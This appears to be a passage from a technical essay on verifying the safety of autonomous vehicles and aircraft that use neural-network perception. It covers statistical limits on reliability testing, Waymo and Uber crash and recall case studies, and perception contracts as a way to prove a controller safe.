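Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, a tester can use the rule of three to say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 0.3%.

The trials have to be independent, so frames can't be counted as separate trials. A million frames at ten per second make up only 28 hours of video and might show 3,000 stop signs. If a component that misses a sign in one frame tends to miss it in every frame, n is 3,000, and the bound is 0.1% instead of 3 in a million.

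The rule also works for hours of operation. To show a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, a tester needs about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years with one machine. Littlewood and Strigini quote this target as the limit on catastrophic failure conditions in civil airliners. They calculate that it leaves roughly a one-in-ten chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They don't consider the target excessive, since an aircraft has many critical systems.

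Butler and Finelli of NASA started from a stricter requirement, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a tester would wait 10 billion hours on average to see one failure. That is 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

A popular shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extend the line. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

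Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a rational observer should believe. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t hours without a failure should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without one. This observer must therefore watch a billion failure-free hours before giving the program an even chance of completing another billion. An observer who watches for only a thousand hours, but wants to give the program an even chance of completing a million, must hold nearly that belief before the test begins.

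Engineers can base such a belief about a spring or a motor on the physics of the part and long experience with similar parts, but they have very little to base one on for a perception network.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the argument to self-driving cars. Their benchmark was American drivers' record of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. They calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show three things with 95% confidence.

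| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles again come from the rule of three, dividing 3 by the rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles. The last row also allows a one-in-five chance of failing to detect a real 20% improvement in safety. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove safety before release by test driving alone, and would have to supplement it with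 methods such as simulation and accelerated testing.

### Simulated miles and real ones

Butler and Finelli found that accelerated testing works for slow systems. If a program receives one input a day and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it this way saves no time.

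A driving simulator can reduce the amount of testing in another way, by skipping uneventful miles. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van in 1 drive out of 100,000, and the car hits 1 in 100 of those pedestrians. Ordinary simulation would need 10 million drives to produce one collision on average. In importance sampling, a standard method of rare-event simulation, the engineer makes the pedestrian step out in every second drive, which is 50,000 times the normal rate. Ten thousand drives then produce about 50 collisions. Dividing the collision rate of 50/10,000 by 50,000 corrects for the extra pedestrians and gives the true rate of 1 in 10 million.

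That answer depends on the figure of 1 in 100,000, which has to come from real streets, and on the network making errors exactly as often on simulated pictures as on real ones. The method can't make a situation more frequent if nobody put it into the simulator. It greatly reduces the number of drives needed, but doesn't solve the problems of hidden conditions and distribution shift.

Fleets have since driven many of the miles that seemed unattainable in 2016. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Over that distance, its cars were in about 180 crashes in which anyone was hurt, 82% fewer than the 1,020 or so that the company estimates for average human drivers in the same areas. They were in about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers. Luck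 can't explain a gap that large, because three crashes in one period are compatible with a long-run average of up to about nine.

The comparison comes from the company, but its crash reports and mileage are public, and outsiders have reached similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, studied Waymo's driverless miles in four cities. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the cars' rate of police-reportable crashes as 68% lower than that of human drivers. The sample was smaller than the company's, with 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, according to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the reduction ranged from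 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but that the cars crashed slightly more often than people in Austin, where they had driven few miles.

Fleet data now show that Waymo's cars crash and injure people less often than the average driver in the places where they operate. The cars have driven more miles than Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed to show a difference in injuries and crashes, and the improvement is much larger than the 20% they assumed, which makes it easier to detect. Waymo lists the main gaps in the comparison. The human benchmark leaves out motorways, the cities get hardly any snow, and the company can't adjust for the time of day. Its correction for unreported minor injury crashes relies on a national estimate that may not fit each city.

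The evidence on deaths is much thinner. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. Even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 275 million miles, and the 11 billion miles are about forty times as far.

The miles driven are little help in showing that a system meets the aviation target. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles take about 11 million hours. Even if the cars had never failed in any way, the rule of three would only put their failure rate below about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, nearly 300 times the target. Butler and Finelli saw two options in this situation: accept a more modest requirement, or give up on proving the requirement by experiment. The first is feasible for cars because human drivers set a modest benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which is also about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Airline passengers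 are unlikely to accept that rate.

### After a software update

A fleet's operating record applies only to the software version that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it may be than the old one. The only way they saw to regain full confidence through testing was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. A programmer repairing ordinary code may change a few lines and can trace what depends on them, but retraining a network can change all its weights at once, and therefore its output for any image.

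On the strictest view, each release resets the count of miles driven to zero. If a company's cars have driven 5 million miles since the last update without a death, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 60 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 55 times the human rate.

Most engineers would give some credit to a developer whose earlier releases all did well. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who starts with no opinion and sees n successes in n attempts should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good releases, that is 11/12, or 92%, which is reassuring but far below the confidence needed to meet a safety requirement. The formula also assumes that the new release resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how alike two programs are.

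A new city has a similar effect, because it changes the operational profile even if the software stays the same. Waymo decides beforehand whether a release is safe enough, using a separate safety case rather than fleet data, and later uses the crash record to check its methods.

### Uncertainty as the system uses it

Engineers ultimately need to know whether the network's errors will make the machine unsafe. A one-metre error, like the one caused by low sun, is harmless when the aircraft is near the centre line but may put it off the taxiway when it is already 7.5 metres from that line.

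Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, build on this point. They argue that an uncertainty measure has no meaning by itself and gains one only from how the rest of the system uses it. They start with a requirement on the system,

P(C(u) > c) < α,

where C(u) is the cost of the command u, for example a penalty for coming too close to another car. The designer chooses the highest acceptable cost c and the probability α of exceeding it. From this requirement and the measured behaviour of the planning and control software, they work backwards to a condition on how the network's stated uncertainty must relate to its actual error.

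One of the two test systems is a driving pipeline, which was run on recorded traffic from Boston and Singapore. A network predicts where another car will go, and a planner chooses a path around it. The network outputs several possible manoeuvres, each with its own probability and spread. Engineers can measure at least two kinds of uncertainty from this output, the spread of the most likely path and how evenly the probability is divided among the manoeuvres. At a junction, the network may predict the paths for a left turn and for going straight with very little spread, but give the two manoeuvres similar probabilities. A planner that uses only the spread to decide how much extra room to leave around the most likely path would then leave little room and not account for the risk that the driver takes the other path.

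Deglurkar and colleagues also compare designs by how much disturbance they tolerate. They search for all the shifts in the input, such as sensor errors of different sizes, under which the average cost stays below c, and count a design as more robust if that set is larger. Engineers can use this to judge whether an uncertainty measure improves a system, which they can't tell from calibration alone.

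Their method has some of the same difficulties. The behaviour was measured on recorded data, so the measurements hold only for similar conditions. They also analyse each pass through the software separately, ignoring how one command changes the next picture, so the analysis would miss an aircraft steering itself to a place not covered by its network's training data.

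## What engineers lose when a component is a black box

Engineers who can't measure how often a part fails may still know how it works. They need that knowledge throughout a safety argument to decide what to prove, which cases to test, how much safety margin to leave, where to look after an accident and what to recheck after a change. When a neural network supplies the machine's position, the controller depends on a part whose workings the engineers don't know.

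### Invariants, worst cases and margins

For the taxiing aircraft, an engineer would suggest a strip around the centre line as the invariant, because the steering law turns a straying aircraft back. If the aircraft is two metres off the line and parallel to it, the law turns it towards the line with a steering angle of −0.74 × 2, or −1.48. But if the network wrongly estimates the position as −0.5 metres, the angle becomes +0.37 and the aircraft turns away. Knowing how aircraft steer doesn't help the engineer guess where in the strip the network might make this error, which could be at a single patch of fresh tar. A computer can search for an invariant that allows for such errors, but only if someone first gives it a model of them.

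Worst cases are easy to find when increasing a quantity always changes the result in the same direction. Weaker brakes always lengthen the stopping distance, so engineers need to check only the weakest. A network's errors may not follow such a pattern. It might detect a line in camera images taken at noon and at night under floodlights but miss it at dusk, so passing a test on the darkest image would not show that it works on brighter ones.

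Some failures also happen only when several conditions occur together. Rick Kuhn, a computer scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives two examples in slides for a workshop on AI and nuclear regulation. In one, a camera failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. In the other, sensors missed street signs, lane markings and pedestrians because of the angle of the car in the rain and the direction of the sun. A white truck or a bright sky may be harmless alone, so an engineer who looks for the worst value of each condition separately can miss the dangerous combination.

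Engineers set margins partly by dividing a requirement among the parts. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that must have fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. In a conventional system, engineers work out how reliable the sensors, actuators and control system must be for the whole car to meet that figure. A brake designer can then design the brakes to meet their share, for example by adding a second hydraulic circuit. A network's developer can add a thousand pictures of wet roads to the training data, but has to retrain the network and measure it again to find out how much they reduce its errors, because this can't be calculated beforehand.

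### Failure modes and typical cases

In a failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace how each failure affects the machine. A hydraulic brake can leak, take in air or wear out its pads, and a mechanic knows what causes each fault and how to spot it early. The National Academies list this analysis as a basic tool of safety engineering and note that safety analysis depends on correct and complete knowledge of the system.

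Engineers can list the errors a pedestrian detector might make. It can miss a person, report one who isn't there, or get the class or position wrong. Engineers can then work out what the car would do in each case. But they don't know what causes the errors, so they can't judge which are likely or which will occur together. They can also easily overlook errors that appear only over several frames, such as a label that keeps changing.

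Testers rely on similar knowledge when they use one test in place of many. Someone who has tested a brake at 20 m/s doesn't repeat the test at 20.1, because nothing in a brake changes between those speeds. In ordinary software, the boundaries are visible in the code. If the code makes the car brake when the sign is less than 40 metres away, a tester tries 39 and 41. Developers of a learned component have to assume that a picture "between" two training pictures will get an answer between theirs. The National Academies say that safety depends on this assumption, and warn that some learning algorithms have inherent difficulty satisfying it.

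People can easily misjudge which images belong in the same set. Kuhn describes an experiment on finding aeroplanes in satellite images, with 21,151 images from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California. A model trained on the northern images did just as well on southern ones, but a model trained on the southern images did worse on northern ones, despite having nearly twice as much training data.

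Kuhn and colleagues explained this by describing each picture with 12 features and dividing each feature into three ranges. That gives 66 pairs of features with nine combinations each, or 594 in all. About 12% of the combinations in the northern pictures were missing from the southern ones, but only 2% of the southern combinations were missing from the north. The northern model had therefore been trained on nearly every combination it was tested on. This is a single experiment explained after the fact, and Kuhn presents the method as promising rather than established.

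### Why running every line of code proves little

Aviation engineers put much of their effort into testing. By Kuhn's figures, verification accounts for 88% of the cost of life-critical aviation software and writing the code for 12%, while the split for consumer software is about even. Engineers judge whether they have tested enough by structural coverage, which measures how much of the program's code and logic the tests have exercised.

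Life-critical aviation software has to meet a strict version, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Take the rule "brake if the car is moving and the sign is less than 40 metres away". Three tests are enough:

| Car moving? | Sign within 40 metres? | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Brake |
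| No | Yes | Don't brake |
| Yes | No | Don't brake |

If the programmer typed "or" instead of "and", the last two tests would expose the mistake. The method works because programmers write a branch for each situation they want to treat differently, so a branch that no test has reached handles a situation that nobody has tested.

A typical neural network runs the same instructions on a picture of an empty road as on a picture of a child. It multiplies, adds and replaces negative results with zero, with no separate branch for pedestrians or for rain. A single test case can therefore satisfy the usual code coverage measures while giving almost no information about whether the network classifies pictures correctly, according to a panel on safety and certification in Humphrey, Shrobe and colleagues (2019), *Panel Summaries and Notes*.

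Testers could count each unit of the network as a branch, since it either passes on a positive number or outputs zero. But even 64 units can form up to 2⁶⁴ on-off patterns, about 18 billion billion, which is too many to test. A less demanding measure, neuron coverage, records only whether the tests have activated each unit at least once. Kuhn objects that this measure is indirect, and that nobody knows how closely it relates to whether the network handles its inputs correctly.

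Kuhn prefers to measure which combinations of conditions the tests include. One example has four yes-or-no conditions and four tests, which cover 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values, or 79%. In these tests, the second and third conditions always have the same value. Suppose the second is whether a white truck is present and the third is whether the sky is dark. The tests then include white trucks and bright skies, but never a white truck against a bright sky. Kuhn's measure would reveal this gap, but only if someone had thought to record the truck's colour, which requires some of the domain knowledge that the engineers were missing.

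The four specialists on the 2019 panel saw the main difficulty as a poor fit between existing certification practice and the methods behind autonomous systems. They found it hard to know how much testing is enough, or whether training data is varied enough to cover the situations a system will meet. They also expected that developers might need to tailor a safety case to each design, because the designs differ so much. Panels like this record which problems specialists recognise, but they can't show how common the problems are or how ordinary project teams deal with them.

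### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself with one human operator aboard struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

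| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
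| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted where an object would go from its past positions and from a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle in a lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. Whenever the software changed an object's label, though, it stopped using the object's past positions. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal, so it treated them as standing still. As a result, it repeatedly treated a woman who had been walking steadily towards the car's path as a new object with no history.

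Even when the label briefly stayed the same, the predicted path was wrong because the software projected vehicles and bicycles along the lane. The designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software could still predict a crossing path for such a person, but only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian.

When the label changed to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact, Uber's car still had room to stop if its software had predicted that the pedestrian would keep walking. The car was about 50 metres away, going by its recorded speeds, and stopping from 20 m/s took about 42 metres. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², but it limited how fast the braking could build up to 5 m/s³, so the 42 metres includes the 1.4 seconds needed to reach full braking.

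The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was only about 22 metres from the pedestrian. It then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, which the designers called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Even after the delay, the software didn't brake hard, because it was designed to use maximum braking only when that could prevent a collision completely. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

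A learned component probably produced the changing labels. Uber wrote in an overview of its machine learning that its self-driving systems used deep learning for functions including object detection and motion planning, and Uber (2020) later described learned models for both detection and prediction. Neither account is specific to the software in the crash. The NTSB describes the discarded history, the missing goals, the one-second delay and the limit on emergency braking as design features. People chose these features, and a different rule for the history could have kept her path each time the label changed.

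Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that its sensors worked ideally. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The operator had a television show streaming on her phone and spent most of the last six seconds looking down. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

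Investigators could trace so much because the learned part passed its results to the rest of the software as labels and positions that people can read. No one can tell from a log of labels why the classifier switched between "vehicle" and "other". Uber's engineers could still repair the software around the classifier without knowing why. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, they kept an object's history when its label changed, removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe. They also left Volvo's emergency braking on.

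Uber replayed the sensor data with its new software and reported that the car would have recognised her as a pedestrian 88 metres away and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The new software contained other changes, so the replay doesn't isolate the effect of the repaired history. Fifteen months after the crash, Uber's director of product safety engineering still listed AI requirements and explainability among the main safety challenges for automated driving (Kenner, 2019, *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for ADS-equipped Vehicles Workshop*).

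### Faults on the border between parts

Two recalls of Waymo's driverless cars in 2026 show that the source of a fault can be obvious or very unclear. In May, NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, received a recall notice about flooded roads. On faster roads, a car might correctly detect a possibly impassable flooded lane but slow down without stopping, so the fault was in its response.

In July, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles that could enter closed motorway construction zones at speed. In one set of events on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the fault to giving too much priority to other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. These causes can be hard to separate. If a network assigns only a middling probability to the cones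 marking a closed lane, a planner that weighs hazards against one another may reasonably give them too little weight. Waymo restricted motorway driving while it looked for the causes, then changed both the recognition and the priorities.

### The school bus recall

A separate fault in the same fleet shows how hard it is to predict what a change will affect. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too soon after stopping for these buses. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles.

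The cars had long included a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, and it had not caused this problem before. A software release in August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off.

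The new predictions may have been at least as accurate as the old ones but differed in a way that set off the older feature. Waymo did not state in the recall report whether the new prediction method was learned, but a learned model probably produced the predictions. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), which Waymo published in the same month, describes using the company's main AI model to predict other road users' behaviour. The feature for priority vehicles may have been ordinary software. Waymo's remedy was to prioritise staying put for a school bus over getting out of the way.

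Waymo's engineers could presumably have searched the code for everything that used the predictions and found the priority-vehicle feature. If the new method was learned, though, they could not have told by inspecting it where its predictions would differ from the old ones. They would have had to run both versions on many scenes, and could have missed a difference involving stopped school buses if none of the scenes included one.

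Chains of learned models make this harder. Uber (2020) describes a detection model that feeds a path prediction model, which feeds a planning model. Each has its own training data and code, and the full dependency graph was at least 15 levels deep in some cases. Uber therefore measured the safety and comfort of the whole car after model updates, partly to catch problems that a change to one model caused in another component.

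Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped correctly and asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. The preliminary account contains no evidence that the prediction method caused this violation.

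In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out why the incidents had continued and whether the remedy was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo completed the update. An engineer can confirm that a rewritten rule works correctly in every case it covers, but it is harder for Waymo to determine whether other routes through the software lead to the same behaviour.

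### Is measured reliability enough?

Many engineers would reply that they have never needed to understand everything they use. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics. Engineers still size pipes for turbulent flow using friction factors from experiments. Reliabilism, a philosophical position Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, supports a similar attitude. On this view, a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't explain the process. If a network's answers are nearly always right, an engineer could trust them on the same grounds.

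Intuition also has a poor record in some of the cases above. In the satellite experiment, more training data sounded better but was worse. In Tempe, people had written both the assumption that objects in a lane travel along it and the delay meant to prevent false alarms. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues for fewer, larger models because they let the data determine what is relevant, "rather than brittle human priors". The company's crash record is good evidence that a system with large learned parts can outperform people who understand their own driving well.

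The argument is weaker when there is too little data. Uber's test cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe loop about 50,000 times before the crash, which is at most about 560,000 miles. A system a hundred times as deadly as the average American driver would have a better than even chance of driving that far without a death. Leahy and colleagues point out that collecting enough data on real roads would mean using unverified systems for a long time. Many boilers exploded while early users of steam engines learned in much the same way.

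A software change creates a similar gap. NHTSA put Waymo's mileage at about two million miles a week in the autumn of 2025, so the fleet drove roughly 14 million miles between the wide release of the faulty software and the start of the repair. No crash resulted from the fault, so crash statistics would not have revealed it. Waymo's engineers did detect it by measurement, when they noticed that cars were passing school buses more often, but by then the cars were already breaking the law on public roads. To find the cause, the engineers had to understand how the software worked.

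Engineers can't derive the friction of turbulent flow from first principles, but they know that in a long straight pipe it depends on two quantities, the roughness of the wall and a number that combines speed, width and viscosity. A few hundred measurements are therefore enough to predict the friction in a pipe that nobody has built yet. For a perception network, engineers have no such short and trustworthy list of the conditions that matter, although some methods can recover parts of one. Reliabilists have a version of the same difficulty, because a process can be reliable on Californian roads in summer and unreliable in snow, and someone has to know which description applies.

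Waymo does not rely on measurement alone. In a section of the same 2026 article headed "You can't build trust with a black box", the company argues against networks that turn pixels directly into steering commands. Its main model must also output objects, their attributes and the layout of the road in a form that other software can check. A separate layer in the car then tests each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo describes this layer as AI-based too, so its engineers must also verify it, but they can write down much of what it is supposed to check.

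## Working out what the component must get right

Engineers who can't explain how a perception network works can still calculate how accurate it has to be. They start from the safety requirement on the whole machine and work backwards to the errors the controller can tolerate. This requires the equations of motion and the control rule, which they know, but not the network's weights. The science magazine Nautilus compares the idea to driving with a faulty speedometer. A driver who knows it is never off by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by keeping the needle 5 below the limit.

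### The stop-sign car with a camera

In the stop-sign proof, the controller received the true distance d. Suppose it now receives an estimate d̂ from a camera and a network, but still knows its speed exactly. At 20 m/s, the car may accelerate only if the true distance is at least 36.0 metres. If the camera may overestimate the distance by up to e metres, then

d ≥ d̂ − e,

and the car is safe if it accelerates only when d̂ is at least 36.0 + e. The rest of the proof carries over unchanged. The invariant is still about the true distance, and whenever the new test passes, the old one would have passed too.

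The size of e depends on how the engineer describes the error. Suppose a camera's error is at most 10% of the true distance, out to 100 metres. A single bound that covers all these distances must be e = 10 metres, which gives a threshold of 46.0 metres. But at the critical distance of 36 metres, the error is at most 3.6 metres, so an engineer who uses the relation d̂ ≤ 1.1d directly needs a threshold of only 39.6 metres. Both thresholds are safe, but the first is 6.4 metres higher than necessary because it allows for a 10-metre error that occurs only far from the sign.

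Underestimates are safe but cause needless braking, and if the camera always reported a distance of zero, the car would never set off. If the camera reads 10% low, the car with the 39.6-metre threshold starts braking 44 metres before the sign, and the car with the 46-metre threshold starts at 51 metres.

Engineers therefore need a second requirement, for usefulness. Suppose the car must be free to accelerate whenever it is 50 metres or more from the sign. If the error can be up to e in either direction, the lowest possible estimate at 50 metres is 50 − e. That estimate must reach the threshold of 36.0 + e, so e can be at most 7 metres. A developer can test a camera against that figure. If no available camera is good enough, the engineers can change the car's speed instead. At 10 m/s the car needs only 9.7 metres to accelerate safely, so e can be up to about 20 metres.

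### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a stated relation M(s, ŝ) between the true state s and the estimated state ŝ that is sufficient for the system to be safe. For the car, d̂ ≤ 1.1d is one. Mitra and colleagues divide the work into two parts:

- Conformance: the estimates that the component produces satisfy M in every state and condition that the contract covers.
- Correctness: the rest of the system meets its safety requirement for every ŝ that M allows.

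A looser contract is easier for the network to meet but makes it harder to prove the controller safe. Every network conforms to a contract that allows any estimate, but no controller is safe under it. A contract that allows only the exact truth makes the safety proof easy, but no network conforms to it.

If both parts hold, safety follows by induction. The machine starts in a safe state, the network's estimate there is one that M allows, and the correctness proof covers whatever the controller does with that estimate. The next state is therefore also safe, and the argument repeats. This looks circular, because the contract must hold in every state the machine can reach, and engineers don't know which states those are until they finish the proof. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) argues that a very rough guess is enough to start. For the car, the guess might be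 "anywhere within 100 metres of the sign", and the proof can then establish something much stronger.

The correctness proof does not include the network, so engineers can use the same tools as for a system without learned components. If developers retrain the network, they have to measure conformance again, but the proof still holds as long as the new network meets the old contract.

A network verifier can't check conformance, or any other requirement on the true distance, by itself. It can show that the network's distance estimates for a set of pictures all lie between 27 and 33 metres, but not that the set contains every picture the camera could take from 30 metres away. Someone has to supply pictures together with the true distances.

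According to *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), the safety standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 assume that requirements are complete and well defined. Contracts are useful to car makers for this reason, because a contract is a requirement that engineers can write in metres and degrees.

A contract can be as simple as one error bound for all states. Mitra and colleagues report that this works where the surroundings hardly change and becomes too restrictive as the surroundings vary more. More flexible contracts can be logical formulas, decision trees or small neural networks. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) generated contracts automatically and found that the contracts also fitted new pictures from the running systems.

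### Keeping a car in its lane

In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) built contracts for a simulated electric car that follows a straight lane. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in 512 by 256 pixel images. Other software uses the markings to calculate the car's distance from the centre of the lane and the angle between the car and the lane. A standard steering rule combines the two. The car is unsafe if it is more than 2 metres from the centre.

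Hsieh and colleagues took all the states within 1.2 metres and 15 degrees of perfect alignment and divided them into 40, 80 or 160 cells. Each cell has its own contract, which is a circle drawn among the possible estimates:

‖ŝ − (As + b)‖ ≤ r,

where s is the true distance and angle. A and b come from linear regression on at least 300 pictures per cell, so the centre of the circle follows the network's typical bias there. (The literature calls the result piecewise affine, because each cell has its own linear formula plus a constant.)

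The radius r comes from the safety requirement, not from the data. Hsieh and colleagues required that the car's tracking error, a number that combines its distance and angle, never grow from one step to the next. An optimiser searches the estimates that would make the steering rule increase this error and finds the one closest to the centre of the circle. The radius is set just below that distance, which makes the circle as large as safety allows. No estimate inside the circle increases the error, so the contract is correct by construction. They confirmed this on C code for the controller with CBMC, a program that checks software against stated conditions.

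They then measured conformance as the share of test pictures for which the estimate fell inside the circle. With 160 cells, several scored above 90%. Smaller cells helped because a straight line fits the network's behaviour better over a small range, and because one difficult state no longer shrinks the circle for a large area. Testing on two-lane roads alone also raised the scores, because the estimates varied less. *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022), the later version of this work, again reports conformance above 90% for parts of the state space.

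The scores were worst where the car was safest. A car that is centred and parallel to the lane has a tracking error of zero, so any wrong estimate makes it steer away and the error grow. The circle therefore shrinks to almost nothing, and no real network's estimates can stay inside it. The same happens when the car is off-centre but already heading back at the right angle, because the distance and the angle then cancel out. When Hsieh and colleagues measured the tracking error differently, the region of poor scores moved accordingly, which is good evidence that the requirement, not LaneNet, caused the poor scores. The pattern was much the same for a robot that drives between rows of corn or tobacco with 23 centimetres to spare on each side.

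The gap is a problem for the induction, which requires the contract to hold at every step, because a well-steered car spends most of its time near the centre. Hsieh and colleagues argue that the gap matters little, since a centred car is in no danger. A less demanding requirement would probably help, such as one that lets the car drift within a narrow strip as long as it turns back at the edges.

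A score of 90% also doesn't mean that the car is safe 90% of the time, because the test pictures were spread evenly over each cell, while a real car visits some states far more often than others. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the score as a probability of safety.

### Landing an aircraft, and shrinking the conditions until the proof succeeds

The lane-keeping contracts cover a fixed set of roads and lighting. Li and colleagues let the conditions vary and searched for the ones in which they could prove a landing safe. In effect, the method produces an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work.

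Li and colleagues simulated an aircraft approaching a runway at 10 m/s, starting 2.3 kilometres away and 120 metres up. A network finds key points of the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation turns these into the aircraft's position and orientation. To land safely, the aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that get smaller towards the runway. They varied the brightness of the ambient light from 0.2 to 1.2, where 1.0 is normal, and the angle of the sun from about −6 to 34 degrees relative to the runway.

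The method repeats three steps:

1. Learn a contract from data. Regression gives the typical estimate for each true state, and a second regression gives a radius large enough to include a chosen share of the estimates.
2. Calculate the reachable set, which contains every state the aircraft could get to if each estimate could be anything the contract allows.
3. Compare this set with the boxes. If it stays inside them, the proof is finished. If at some moment it lies entirely outside, the method has found a counterexample. If it is partly outside, the method splits the starting states into smaller groups, removes some of the conditions furthest from working well, and starts again.

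The removal step always keeps one set of conditions in which the system is known to work, here normal light with the sun straight along the runway. As the conditions narrow, the estimates vary less, and both the radius and the reachable set shrink.

The radius is set by the data here, so the engineers have to decide how many samples are enough. Li and colleagues wanted at least 90% of estimates to satisfy the contract. They accepted a gap ε of one percentage point between the measured share and the true one, and a probability δ of 0.1% that the gap would be larger. A standard inequality gives the number of samples:

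n = ln(1/δ) / 2ε² = 6.91 / 0.0002, or about 34,500.

They used 40,000. After 12 rounds the proof succeeded, with 92.4% of the samples satisfying the final contract.

The surviving conditions form an irregular set of light levels and sun angles. Most settings with light below 0.6 or above 1.15 dropped out. So did a group of settings with nearly normal light and the sun at about 14 to 23 degrees, because glare made the runway too bright for the network to find its key points. The network worked well at the same sun angles in dimmer light, between 0.4 and 0.6, because the sun made up for the missing brightness.

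Li and colleagues then simulated 30 landings under the surviving conditions, and all 30 stayed inside the boxes. Under the conditions they had removed, 8 out of 10 landings failed. When they widened the range of starting heights from 118–122 metres to 100–140 metres, the method reported a counterexample, and all 30 simulated landings from that group of starting states failed. Results were similar for a drone that flies through a series of gates. All 20 flights inside the approved conditions were safe and 19 out of 20 outside them failed, although the drone's contract covered only 72.4% of the samples.

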